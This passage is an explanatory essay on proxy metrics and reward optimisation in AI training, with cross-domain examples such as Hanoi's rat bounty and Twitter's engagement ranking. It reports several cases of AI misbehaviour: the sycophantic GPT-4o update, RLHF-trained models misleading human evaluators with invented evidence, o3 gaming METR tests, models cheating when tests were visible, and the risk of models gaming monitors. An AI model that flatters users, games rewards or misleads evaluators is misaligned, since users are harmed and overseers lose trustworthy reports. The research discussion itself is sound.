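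The choice of judge probably explains part of the difference between the two papers. Coste and colleagues measured success by another reward model's score, so if that model also overrated lists, more lists would have counted as progress. Eisenstein and colleagues also used automatic judges for their scores, but they read the answers too. A judge not trained on the same human comparisons detected more reward hacking than one that was.

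Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with the fact that scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable. A reward model that learns from comparisons only has to get the differences right, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as 103 and 101. If one model happens to use low numbers for a question, its score will be the lowest whatever the answer is like. They had to add a training term that pulls scores towards zero before it made sense to take a minimum or a median. Even then, the minimum did worse overall than the other rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

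A balanced scorecard was designed to measure different things, whereas an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same comparisons gives five estimates of one metric. Combining the models can cancel out some of their random error, but it can't add anything that the raters failed to notice.

Later research has largely tried to reduce the memory and computing time that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to avoid these demands by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) builds a reward model from several specialised parts and then merges them. It also describes related methods that share most of one model between several scorers or average the models' parameters. Merging saves computing time, but a merged model gives only one score, so developers can no longer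 use disagreement between models as a warning, as Coste and colleagues did.

### Rubrics

A rubric is closer to a real scorecard. It lists what a good answer to a question should contain, and a language model checks the answer against each item. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for plain language. An answer that met every item except the ambulance would get a suitably low 3 points out of 8. But if the rubric had ten more items worth a point each, the same answer could get 13 out of 18. Long rubrics therefore need to set a minimum requirement for the most important items or give them much more weight than the rest.

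Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models on scores of this kind in medicine and science. They compared adding up the points with showing a judging model the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The overall score worked better in their experiments. The second method resembles leaving the metrics uncombined for a person to weigh, except that a model weighs them and nobody has written down how much each metric counts.

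Rubrics make a metric easier to inspect and repair, since a doctor can read the list and see that it omits calling an ambulance. But the scores on the items aren't necessarily independent. If one model checks every item and scores confident writing too highly, a confident answer may gain points throughout the list. Adding a separate monitor to look for cheating doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn to game the monitor's score too once developers train against it.

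### Can one number express any goal?

Every method that trains a model on several metrics turns them into one number or one ranking. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) are comfortable with this. In *Reward is enough*, they propose that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich environment could develop all the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs sight, memory and the ability to plan for the winter.

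Vamplew and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective, rather than a scalar reward (a single number). They also think that even if a single reward did produce intelligence, relying on it would risk unsafe or unethical behaviour. This last point is compatible with much of what Silver and colleagues claim, because an agent can be very intelligent and still pursue the wrong goal.

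If people can rank a finite list of options from best to worst, one number is enough to express their preferences. The company that prefers C to B and B to A can give C, B and A scores of 3, 2 and 1. The number doesn't have to be an average, and some objections to single numbers apply only to averages. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two metrics. Whatever weights the company chooses, as long as they add up to 1, one of the lopsided options gets a weighted average of at least 5, so the balanced option, which gets 4, never ranks first. Ranking the options by their lowest score puts the balanced option first, and the lowest score is also a single number.

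Some goals cannot be combined into a single score. Suppose people want as much safety as possible and care about clarity only to break ties, and both can vary continuously. Each level of safety then needs its own non-overlapping range of scores to leave room for different levels of clarity. There are more levels of safety than there are separate ranges on the number line, so no scoring formula works. This rarely matters in practice, because real tests have a limited number of possible scores. If safety goes up in whole points and clarity runs from 0 to 10, giving safety a weight of 11 always puts it first.

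The scalar view is therefore fairly defensible as a claim about what numbers can represent, but it is much less helpful for choosing the number. The company could assign 3, 2 and 1 only because it had already decided which version it preferred. Marklund and colleagues' argument about information concerns this difficulty, and it would apply to three rewards as much as to one.

Keeping the rewards separate has a more modest advantage. If the company later learns that patients were harmed because the assistant wasn't cautious enough, it can return to its table, give caution more weight and switch from A to C. With only the averages, it would have to test every version again. The table won't help if the harm came from the assistant forgetting what patients had told it the day before, because none of the three metrics measured memory.

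## Human review and the people affected

A doctor who used the medical assistant every day for a week would probably notice its poor memory without the help of a metric. This is the usual reason for keeping people involved. But the company could give the doctor quite different jobs:

- She could review the assistant before release, with the power to stop a version that scored well.
- She could rate thousands of answers, which the company would use to train the assistant.
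- She could help decide what to measure, for example by asking for a memory test.

Ratings are a metric too, so using them doesn't avoid the problem with metrics. Once the company trains the assistant on the doctor's ratings, the assistant learns to produce whatever she approves of, including answers she approves of by mistake. She would also make mistakes as a reviewer, but training would not steer the assistant toward them unless someone used her verdicts in training. If the company kept submitting new versions until she passed one, her approval would become a target as well.

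### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main existing reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

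Adding a metric can do harm when it reduces the weight of a better one. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 6 and a flattering one 4, while users rate them 5 and 8. If the users' ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins by 5.8 to 4.8. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 6 to 5.5.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company followed the users' data and released the update despite the testers'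 doubts.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that training had just rewarded. The testers' impressions were more independent, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they doubted half of all updates, blocking every update they doubted would be hard to justify. Even a full record of the testers' doubts would be short, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

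OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and block launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. The last promise matters most, if OpenAI keeps it, because it would let reviewers overrule a metric. The sycophancy tests are useful, but they turn a problem people have already noticed into another metric and cover only that problem.

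### Wrong answers that convince people

ChatGPT users had no particular reason to check the answers they rated. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were paid to judge answers correctly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model.

The researchers trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on the judgements of people who had worked without a time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The other task was programming. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.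 They had seen in a pilot study that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, and 10 students who could program. For 250 problems per task, these evaluators judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

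| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly any more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

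Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, but after training its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

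When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This supports the contingency side, because it shows that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than optimisation as such. But rewarding correctness works only where someone can measure it, and the researchers chose both tasks because a computer could check the answers.

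The time limit also matters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, and most people would need about 15 minutes to read one. Panels of three to five people had originally established the correct answers without a time limit. So the study measured hurried human judgement against a standard set by slower human judgement.

Giving the raters more time may not be enough, though. The reward model in the first row copied the judgements of people who had no time limit, and the trained model still misled evaluators. This could be because those people made mistakes or because the reward model copied their judgements badly, as in the experiments on over-optimisation.

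Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers can be fooled in the same way. They also tried an automatic detector based on a model's internal activity. Their detector did little better than guessing on these models, which nobody had trained to deceive, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at identifying bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to produce it.

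### Help from another AI

Developers hope that AI can help people review AI. One model might break a task into parts, write tests, or criticise another model's answer. Two models might also debate in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had not tested most of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, the kind reviewers most need help with.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides broader evidence on people working with AI. It combined the results of 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, and an effect of that size is usually considered small. Combinations did worse in tasks that involved decisions and in cases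 where the AI alone was better than people, but did better where people alone were better than the AI.

This is discouraging, since reviewing an answer is a decision and AI systems are improving. But the comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever does better, so a reviewer may still do better with the AI's help than without it. And a company that wants a check on its AI can't leave the decision to the AI, even if the AI is usually right.

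### The case against human judgement

Psychologists have long compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. An expert might read a patient's file and predict whether treatment will work, while a formula adds up the same facts with fixed weights. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined many such studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts, and they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

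According to University of Minnesota course notes on this research, formulas did better than experts in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. Training and experience made no measurable difference. Interviews increased the formulas' advantage. People appear to be fairly good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision.

How well people predict compared with an algorithm also depends on feedback. An earlier experiment found that untrained people could predict whether defendants would reoffend about as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people did not find out immediately whether each prediction was right. People who rate chatbot answers usually don't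 find out whether their ratings were right either.

People also share biases. Earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite found that people approve wrong answers when they are assertive, flattering or long. In Wen and colleagues' own programming evaluations, the verdicts of two evaluators correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than an evaluator's verdict did with whether the program really worked (0.49). If the evaluators' mistakes had been unrelated, the correlation between two of them would have been only 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. Much of their agreement therefore came from making the same mistakes, which asking more evaluators would not fix.

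### Which errors people catch

These comparisons can only cover predictions that researchers can score against an outcome someone has already chosen and recorded. For example, the stroke model could have beaten every doctor at predicting stroke codes without anyone discovering its flaw, because that required noticing that a colonoscopy is an odd warning sign of a stroke.

The Minnesota notes add that in the eight studies where experts did better than the formula, the experts had more data. This is consistent with people being most useful when they know about a feature the formula omits. However, eight studies are not much evidence, and experts can give relevant information the wrong weight. The interviews also gave experts extra information without helping them.

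*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes predicting world events as a field where a formula has little to learn from, because the data are hard to quantify and it is unclear which past cases are comparable. People do most of the forecasting, though algorithms are essential for combining many people's forecasts. AI review could work in a similar way, with people looking for problems and a formula weighing the ones people already know how to measure.

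The two AI cases fit this division fairly well. OpenAI's testers could try whatever they liked, and some sensed a change that nobody had thought to measure. Wen's evaluators had to judge a series of answers quickly, and the model's training had made its wrong answers harder to recognise. People are probably better at discovering a new kind of problem than at catching every instance of it.

### Qualitative accounts

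Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts, which makes use of this ability. They quote Chris Wiggins, a data scientist at the New York Times, who argued that developers cannot know in advance everything users will experience, and so cannot know which metrics will capture it. For example, even if a technology company has figures on the hiring, promotion and departure of people from under-represented groups, Thomas and Uminsky would still want someone to listen to those employees.

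They put written documentation in the same category. A model card, for example, describes a model's intended uses, assumptions and limitations alongside its test scores. This can stop a hospital from relying on a score that came from patients very different from its own. But developers write these documents, and they can't include problems they haven't noticed.

Interviews can reveal such problems. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who use social media clearly distinguished the posts that attract attention from those an ideal feed would put first. They also judged a feed as a whole, for example by whether it had a good balance of views. A platform could not learn this by asking about one post at a time, because balance depends on the whole feed.

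### What people click and what they say they want

Surveys can test this difference on more people. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied Twitter in February 2023, when its algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

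The table compares the algorithm's choices with the most recent posts. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the recent posts varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
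| Whether readers wanted such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so it was succeeding on its metric. Overall, people slightly preferred its choices to the most recent posts, but they liked its political choices less. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted to see on average, but a poor one for political posts.

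*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the same site after Twitter became X. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), 715 users completed a survey about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Bernstein, the senior researcher, thinks platforms misread angry replies to a post as a desire for more posts like it.

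People's stated preferences are still a proxy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by stated preference, which made the feed less angry and less partisan. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers could reduce hostility towards the other side by ranking the less hostile post higher when readers liked two posts equally. They caution that a platform would have many more than 20 posts to choose from, and that their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

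They measured feelings immediately after people read each post, so they couldn't tell whether the effects last. A later experiment gives some evidence that they can. Researchers assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching from it to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, so removing the metric may not quickly undo its influence.

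### Letting people choose the objective

Thomas and Uminsky also recommend involving a range of people, especially those most affected, from the time developers first design a metric. They cite a toolkit that includes the question of whose interests the developers have assumed without asking. They also cite the writer Tom Slee, who argues that companies have an incentive to choose rules that suit themselves, and that Facebook's news feed might be better in the hands of journalists who don't share the company's financial interests.

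*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, in which users changed a system's objective by choosing how much weight it gave to different values when ranking posts. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 3 and achievement a weight of 1. A post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for achievement gets 6 points. It ranks above a post that scores 0 for caring and 4 for achievement, which gets 4 points.

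The order of the new feeds was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking, and the values that participants had chosen became more prominent. The increase in prominence follows partly from the method, because the researchers used a language model's scores of how strongly each post expressed each value both to rank the feeds and to evaluate them. If the model wrongly gives a sentimental advertisement a high score for caring, the feed will promote it and the evaluation will count this as a success. Choosing the objective lets people influence what the system pursues, but someone still has to build a metric for that objective.

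These people were also choosing for themselves, which is much easier than agreeing on one objective for everybody. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in ChatGPT's default behaviour, but it did not explain how it would resolve disagreements.

Users are not the only people affected. In Milli's experiment, using readers' preferences barely reduced hostility towards their opponents, and nobody asked those opponents what they wanted. Researchers at Northwestern University instead chose the objective themselves. According to Northwestern University (2026), they ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower, which reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. Readers might never have asked for that feed. People who discuss what to measure may also decide against using a metric or,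 as Manheim suggests, reconsider what they want the numbers for.

### Cost and volume

Good review takes a lot of time. If four people each spent 15 minutes judging an answer in Wen's reading task, each verdict would take an hour of work, and 100,000 verdicts would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Wen and colleagues regard such judgements as too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. Platforms have a similar problem collecting stated preferences, because people click constantly but seldom answer surveys.

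People cannot feasibly review everything a popular chatbot writes. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them asked only one question, and a reviewer spent three minutes on each answer, the company would need about 625,000 full-time reviewers. About 63 reviewers could check one answer in 10,000. They would probably notice a widespread habit such as flattery, but a fault that affected one answer in a million would reach 500 people a week and appear in their sample only about once every 20 weeks.

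Companies can save time by sending reviewers only the answers that an automatic check flags. This works for known faults, but reviewers then see only answers selected by a metric and may never see one with an unfamiliar fault. Some reviewers therefore need to read random answers, or use the system freely as OpenAI's testers did, even though most of what they read will be fine.

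## What both sides assume, and who rejects it

Reviewers who read random answers are looking for a gap between the metric and the goal that nobody has noticed yet. The most direct exchange between the two positions is about whether reviewers should always expect to find one. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argued in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that proxies fail for the same underlying reason in governments, firms, brains and evolution. In 2024 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed their article with 20 commentaries and their response.

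### Pressure and failure

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats, and later for tails alone because the corpses were piling up. Residents brought in thousands of tails. But people began to see live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the money. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the population surged.

John and colleagues call the officials a regulator and the residents agents. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents for a high score on a proxy. Neither has to be a person, and John and colleagues describe addiction in the same way. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of value, a drug raises that signal directly, and the habits that lead to the drug grow stronger even though no part of the brain is trying to cheat.

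They make three main claims:

1. A system with a goal will typically use a proxy to pursue it.
2. Rewarding or selecting agents for the proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart.
3. The two diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances or limits this pressure.

The pressure arises only if the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to affect the proxy or the goal without affecting the other equally. Suppose a teacher spends four hours a week encouraging curiosity, which adds only to learning; five explaining methods, which adds to both learning and marks; and one teaching exam tricks, which adds only to marks. If each hour adds one unit, learning is 9 and marks are 6.

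The school then starts paying the teacher for marks, and the teacher stops spending four hours on curiosity. If the teacher spends those hours explaining methods, marks rise to 10 and learning stays at 9. If they go to exam tricks, marks also rise to 10 but learning falls to 5. The pressure is the same in both cases, because the school pays for anything that raises marks.

John and colleagues expect the bad outcome to be common because shortcuts often seem to take the agents less effort, and a more complicated system probably contains more of them. They admit that this link between complexity and failure "remains to be rigorously tested".

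Several things can limit the pressure. Some signals are impossible to fake because the goal itself produces them. A regulator may also be under pressure of its own. For example, if a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, staff may cut calls short and lose sales, which gives managers who want the firm to survive a reason to change the target.

Competition can also keep a bad proxy in place. Princeton University tried on its own to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually dropped the policy.

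### Three objections

The biologist Peter Nonacs objected that some supposed failures disappear once we identify the goal correctly. A peahen that chooses a mate with a huge tail may get sons with huge tails, who will attract mates. If her goal is to have such sons, the tail is a good guide, whatever it indicates about health. John and colleagues reply that no goal is the correct one. They argue that proxy failure is always relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and that what is good for one peacock may be bad for peafowl as a whole.

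José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, blamed the goal instead of the proxy. He argued that no single measure can capture an abstract aim such as justice, and that institutions can survive for centuries on an "illusion of accomplishment". Hanoi's officials were trying to build an ideal France in Asia, but French sewers in a tropical climate were a perfect home for rats. In his view, the plan was hopeless no matter how officials counted the rats.

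The response accepts that some goals deserve to be abandoned but says Fernández-Dols goes too far, because a proxy can still help people approach an ideal they will never reach. His example also suggests a reason to care about the proxy. The pile of tails looked like progress, but an accurate count of live rats would have shown the officials that the campaign was not working.

The psychologist Bruce Burns thought the main problem was conflict between the regulator's goals and the agents'. He described a rule for treating heart attack patients that uses at most three yes-or-no questions, about heart rate, age and blood pressure. The rule can be wrong, but it doesn't get worse with use, presumably because doctors and hospitals both want to treat the patients who will benefit most. The residents of Hanoi, by contrast, cared more about their income than about the number of rats.

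Fernández-Dols cites an experiment that supports this. Participants could earn undeserved money by misreporting a coin toss, and they did so when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when the instructions were clear and fair. John and colleagues agree that regulators should look for common ground, but point out that many agents have no goals to align. This limits how far Burns's remedy can help in AI. A developer can't appeal to the good intentions of an untrained model, because training is partly meant to give it those intentions.

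### Can anyone test the claim?

The exchange lets the in-principle side be right that there is pressure toward proxy failure and the contingency side be right that failure depends on conditions. The article's subtitle calls proxy failure only an "inherent risk". But this agreement may be too easy, because every outcome seems to fit it. If a proxy fails, we can say that nothing counterbalanced the pressure, and if it holds up, that something did. The reply to Nonacs also grants that for any system we can name a goal on which no proxy has failed, which adds another way to make the account fit any outcome.

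Someone could make the same complaint about gravity, which pulls on a book whether the book falls or rests on a table. Physicists can answer the complaint because they can weigh the book and remove the table. John and colleagues have no unit for pressure, and they say it is unclear what a formal model of their mechanism would look like.

Researchers can still test the claim that pressure on a proxy makes it worse. If they fix the goal in advance, then identify and remove whatever is holding the pressure back, the proxy should get worse. *ImpossibleBench* comes close to this test, because models rarely cheated unless they could see the tests. Kaggle's organisers could run a stricter version by publishing the test labels during a contest. If the scores still predicted performance on new data after thousands of further submissions, the claim would be hard to defend.

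Even a successful experiment would cover only one kind of system, and rewards don't always have the expected effect. The smallpox campaign's payments for reported cases probably made its count more accurate. John and colleagues could reply that such payments give people a reason to invent cases as well as find them. Whether the count improves depends on which effect is larger and how well officials verify the reports.

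So the claim is testable when someone states it for a particular system, but it is too imprecise to show that proxy failure is likely in AI generally. John and colleagues leave a full analysis of AI to others. The remaining question is how strong the pressure is in a given training run and how strong the safeguards are.

### Four assumptions

The two sides reach different conclusions, but they agree about more than the pressure. Neth argues that under plausible conditions optimising a proxy eventually does harm. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, philosophers who commented on the article, are more hopeful. They say that animal welfare researchers relied too heavily on signs of stress, such as hormone levels, but that a few well-chosen measures of different aspects of welfare could give stable results.

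| Shared assumption | Neth | Browning and Veit |
|---|---|---|
| A goal exists apart from the metric | "we have a true utility function but can't write it down" | "the goal is broadly to improve the lives of animals" |
| Harm comes from optimising, not from measuring | "if we keep optimizing, the proxy might no longer be valid" | Incentives led to "the measures becoming worse proxies for the target state of welfare" |
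| Seeing the gap takes information from outside the metric | "knowing when proxies are failing is a difficult problem" | They recommend "additional proxies that are better able to capture" what stress measures overlook |
| Metrics remain useful | "we sometimes use proxy optimization to make things better" | Use several measures "without becoming too attached to any single one" |

Each assumption has its critics, and the first has the most.

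### When the goal changes to fit the metric

Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring more about the step count than about her health. She might walk up and down the hall at midnight to reach 10,000 steps, even though sleep would be healthier. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people with rich and subtle values encounter a simplified, usually numerical version of them and start to base their decisions on that version instead.

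This casts doubt on the assumption that the goal stays the same. If the walker now wants steps, the counter measures her goal perfectly, and she will tell a researcher who asks that it serves her well. The usual sign of proxy failure, a gap between the score and what people want, has disappeared because what she wants has changed. The same could happen when a social media platform checks its feed against users' stated preferences, if using the feed has already changed those preferences.

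A change of goal is not bad in itself. Someone might take up running for her health and discover that she loves racing. Nguyen objects that the new value comes ready-made. An institution or company designed the metric to be easy to collect and compare across many people, so it is unlikely to suit any one person's life as well as a value she has worked out for herself.

Neth agrees that proxy metrics distort our values but doubts that this is enough to show they are bad overall, since they also help people decide when their real values are too complicated to measure. His mathematics can't represent value capture because it assumes the true goal never changes.

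Sociologists have written about value capture since 1940, under the name "goal displacement". John and colleagues discuss whether it has happened in academic publishing, where researchers compete to appear in highly cited journals. They think it is incomplete there because so many researchers still complain about it. Such complaints are a useful test, since value capture is complete only when nobody remembers what the metric was for. Until then, researchers can ask people who have not used the metric, or who have stopped using it.

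### Was the goal ever well defined?

A different criticism is that the goal may never have been clear. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach apply measurement theory from the social sciences to computer systems. Teaching ability and the risk of reoffending are constructs, which are properties that researchers cannot observe and must infer from data. Researchers have to define a construct before they can ask whether a number measures it well, and people disagree deeply about how to define some constructs. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness is.

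If they are right, it may be a mistake to say that a proxy has drifted away from "the" goal. Suppose a lender changes its software to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, and the software now rejects some people who would have repaid. The metric has worked for someone who thinks fairness means equal approval rates but failed for someone who thinks it means treating people with the same prospects alike, and better measurement won't resolve their disagreement.

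In another commentary on John and colleagues, Higgins and colleagues suggest how researchers come to overlook such questions. Psychologists often accept a test score without enough evidence that it measures the trait it is named after. Studies with simple scores are easier to publish and explain, so researchers gradually stop asking the harder questions about meaning, a process Higgins and colleagues call "proxy pruning". By the time someone optimises the score, the construct may be no more than a label for it.

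Neth offers a partial reply, because his argument assumes little about the true goal. He can show that fully optimising a proxy misses the best result if he knows only which states of the world are best, without knowing how good each one is or how the others rank. Showing that optimisation leaves things worse than today requires a ranking of states from better to worse, but that ranking can be incomplete.

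Suppose some parents think education is mainly about employment and others think it is mainly about citizenship. They would rank most schools differently, but they might all agree that any school whose pupils never learn to think for themselves is worse than the present one. It doesn't matter if one parent scores the present school 6 and such a school 4 while another scores them 60 and 1, or if they disagree about every other school. If optimising exam marks would remove independent thought entirely, it would leave things worse by all these parents' standards.

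This answers the critics where people agree about what would be terrible, which is probably more common than agreement about what would be ideal. It doesn't help in the lender's case, because the two sides disagree about whether the change was an improvement. Neth's features also have to be definite quantities with a lowest value. Jacobs and Wallach could ask what the lowest value of "independent thought" is and who decides when a school has reached it.

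The reply also applies only to extreme optimisation. Developers who want to know whether this month's model is slightly better than last month's need to compare two similar states, which an incomplete ranking is most likely to leave unranked.

### Harm without optimisation

Both sides blame optimisation more than measurement, but a metric can mislead people before anyone tries to raise it. When several commentaries on their paper gave examples of this, John and colleagues responded by separating open proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor to start with, from the closed kind they had first defined, in which optimising the proxy made it worse.

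Open and closed failure can require opposite remedies. In open failure, where the proxy is merely limited, relying on it more may still help, but in closed failure this will tend to do more damage. The health-care software that predicted costs instead of needs is an open failure, because the gap existed before anyone used the score. The answers that got worse as Gao and colleagues trained against a reward model are a closed failure. A developer who finds a gap can tell which kind it is by optimizing slightly harder for the proxy and checking whether the gap widens.

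Close supervision can also do harm by changing how people feel about their work. John and colleagues point out that targets can insult doctors or scientists by implying that they don't already want to help patients or do good science. Some may then lose the motivation that made them do the unmeasured parts of the job. This can happen even if nobody games the targets, and it might not show up in any metric.

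### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, disputes a less visible part of the same assumption. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that we should not expect a trained system to try to maximise its reward, although many arguments about AI rely on the idea that it does. Rewards shape a model's habits during training, but the model need not pursue reward or even have a concept of it.

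Suppose a developer trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin and presses a button to reward it each time it does. A robot that maximised reward would try to seize the button. But if the robot never touched the button during training, no reward strengthened a habit of pressing it. Training strengthened habits such as picking up cans and heading for the bin, and the robot might have learned only these.

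This weakens the link between the theorems and real systems. The machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model keeps raising its proxy as far as it can. Neth notes that treating AI systems as maximisers is controversial, and sets the debate aside. If Turner is right, a flawed reward might still produce a good system, and a perfect reward might produce a system with bad habits that happened to score well in training.

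Training still favours parameters that lead to high scores, even if the model doesn't have high scores as a goal. If a reward model overrates long answers, training with it will produce long-winded assistants, whatever their goals. John and colleagues make the same point about evolution and the brain, where a proxy can fail even if no agent has intentions. Turner's argument therefore applies mainly to what a system will do after training, in situations where it could seize control of its reward or of the people who provide it.

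The evidence from language models is mixed. o3 received no reward in METR's tests but still gamed them. That looks more like pursuing a score than like a robot's habit of tidying up, though Turner could say that training had rewarded the habit of raising scores. The inoculation experiments fit his view better, because the model learned different things from the same reward when the instructions changed.

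### Looking from outside

The third assumption is the hardest to reject because a simple argument supports it. If two classes have identical marks, but one understands the subject and the other has memorised the answers, no calculation that uses only the marks can tell them apart, so finding out which is which requires other information.

Even in the English ambulance records, recognizing the suspicious spike at eight minutes took knowledge from outside the target. The spike was in the metric's own data, but it was suspicious only to someone who knew how accurately recorded response times are usually distributed. Patterns within a metric can show people where to look if they already know something about what normal data look like.

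A harder problem is that the outside information may be another proxy. In his commentary on John and colleagues, the evolutionary biologist David Haig makes the related point that we need some metric of "better" before we can ask whether intuition or objective metrics lead to better decisions. An imperfect check is still enough for most purposes, provided it has different weaknesses from the metric and nobody has optimised against it.

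### Why both sides keep their metrics

John and colleagues explain why even critics of metrics keep using them. Many goals can't be observed directly, nobody can predict all the consequences of an action, and anyone who must choose consistently between options needs a way to rank them. John and colleagues also think hacking and counter-hacking can lead to progress. Drug companies found ways around one regulation after another in the twentieth century, yet medicines became far safer than when people sold arsenic as a cure-all.

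Some commentators would use fewer metrics. Samuelsson argues that children learn a great deal through play, which nobody scores, and that relying only on educational targets can make them learn less. John and colleagues welcome this argument but would still check that children can read and count. Haig adds that people may work harder for excellence when they don't know how they will be judged.

Haig also points out that clear criteria make it easier for students to game their grades but harder for a teacher to favour some students unfairly. A school that abolishes its mark scheme therefore reduces the risk of gaming but increases the risk of favouritism. AI developers have even less choice, because training needs some number to optimise. They can decide which number to use, how hard to optimise it and what else to look at.

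### Who has to prove it

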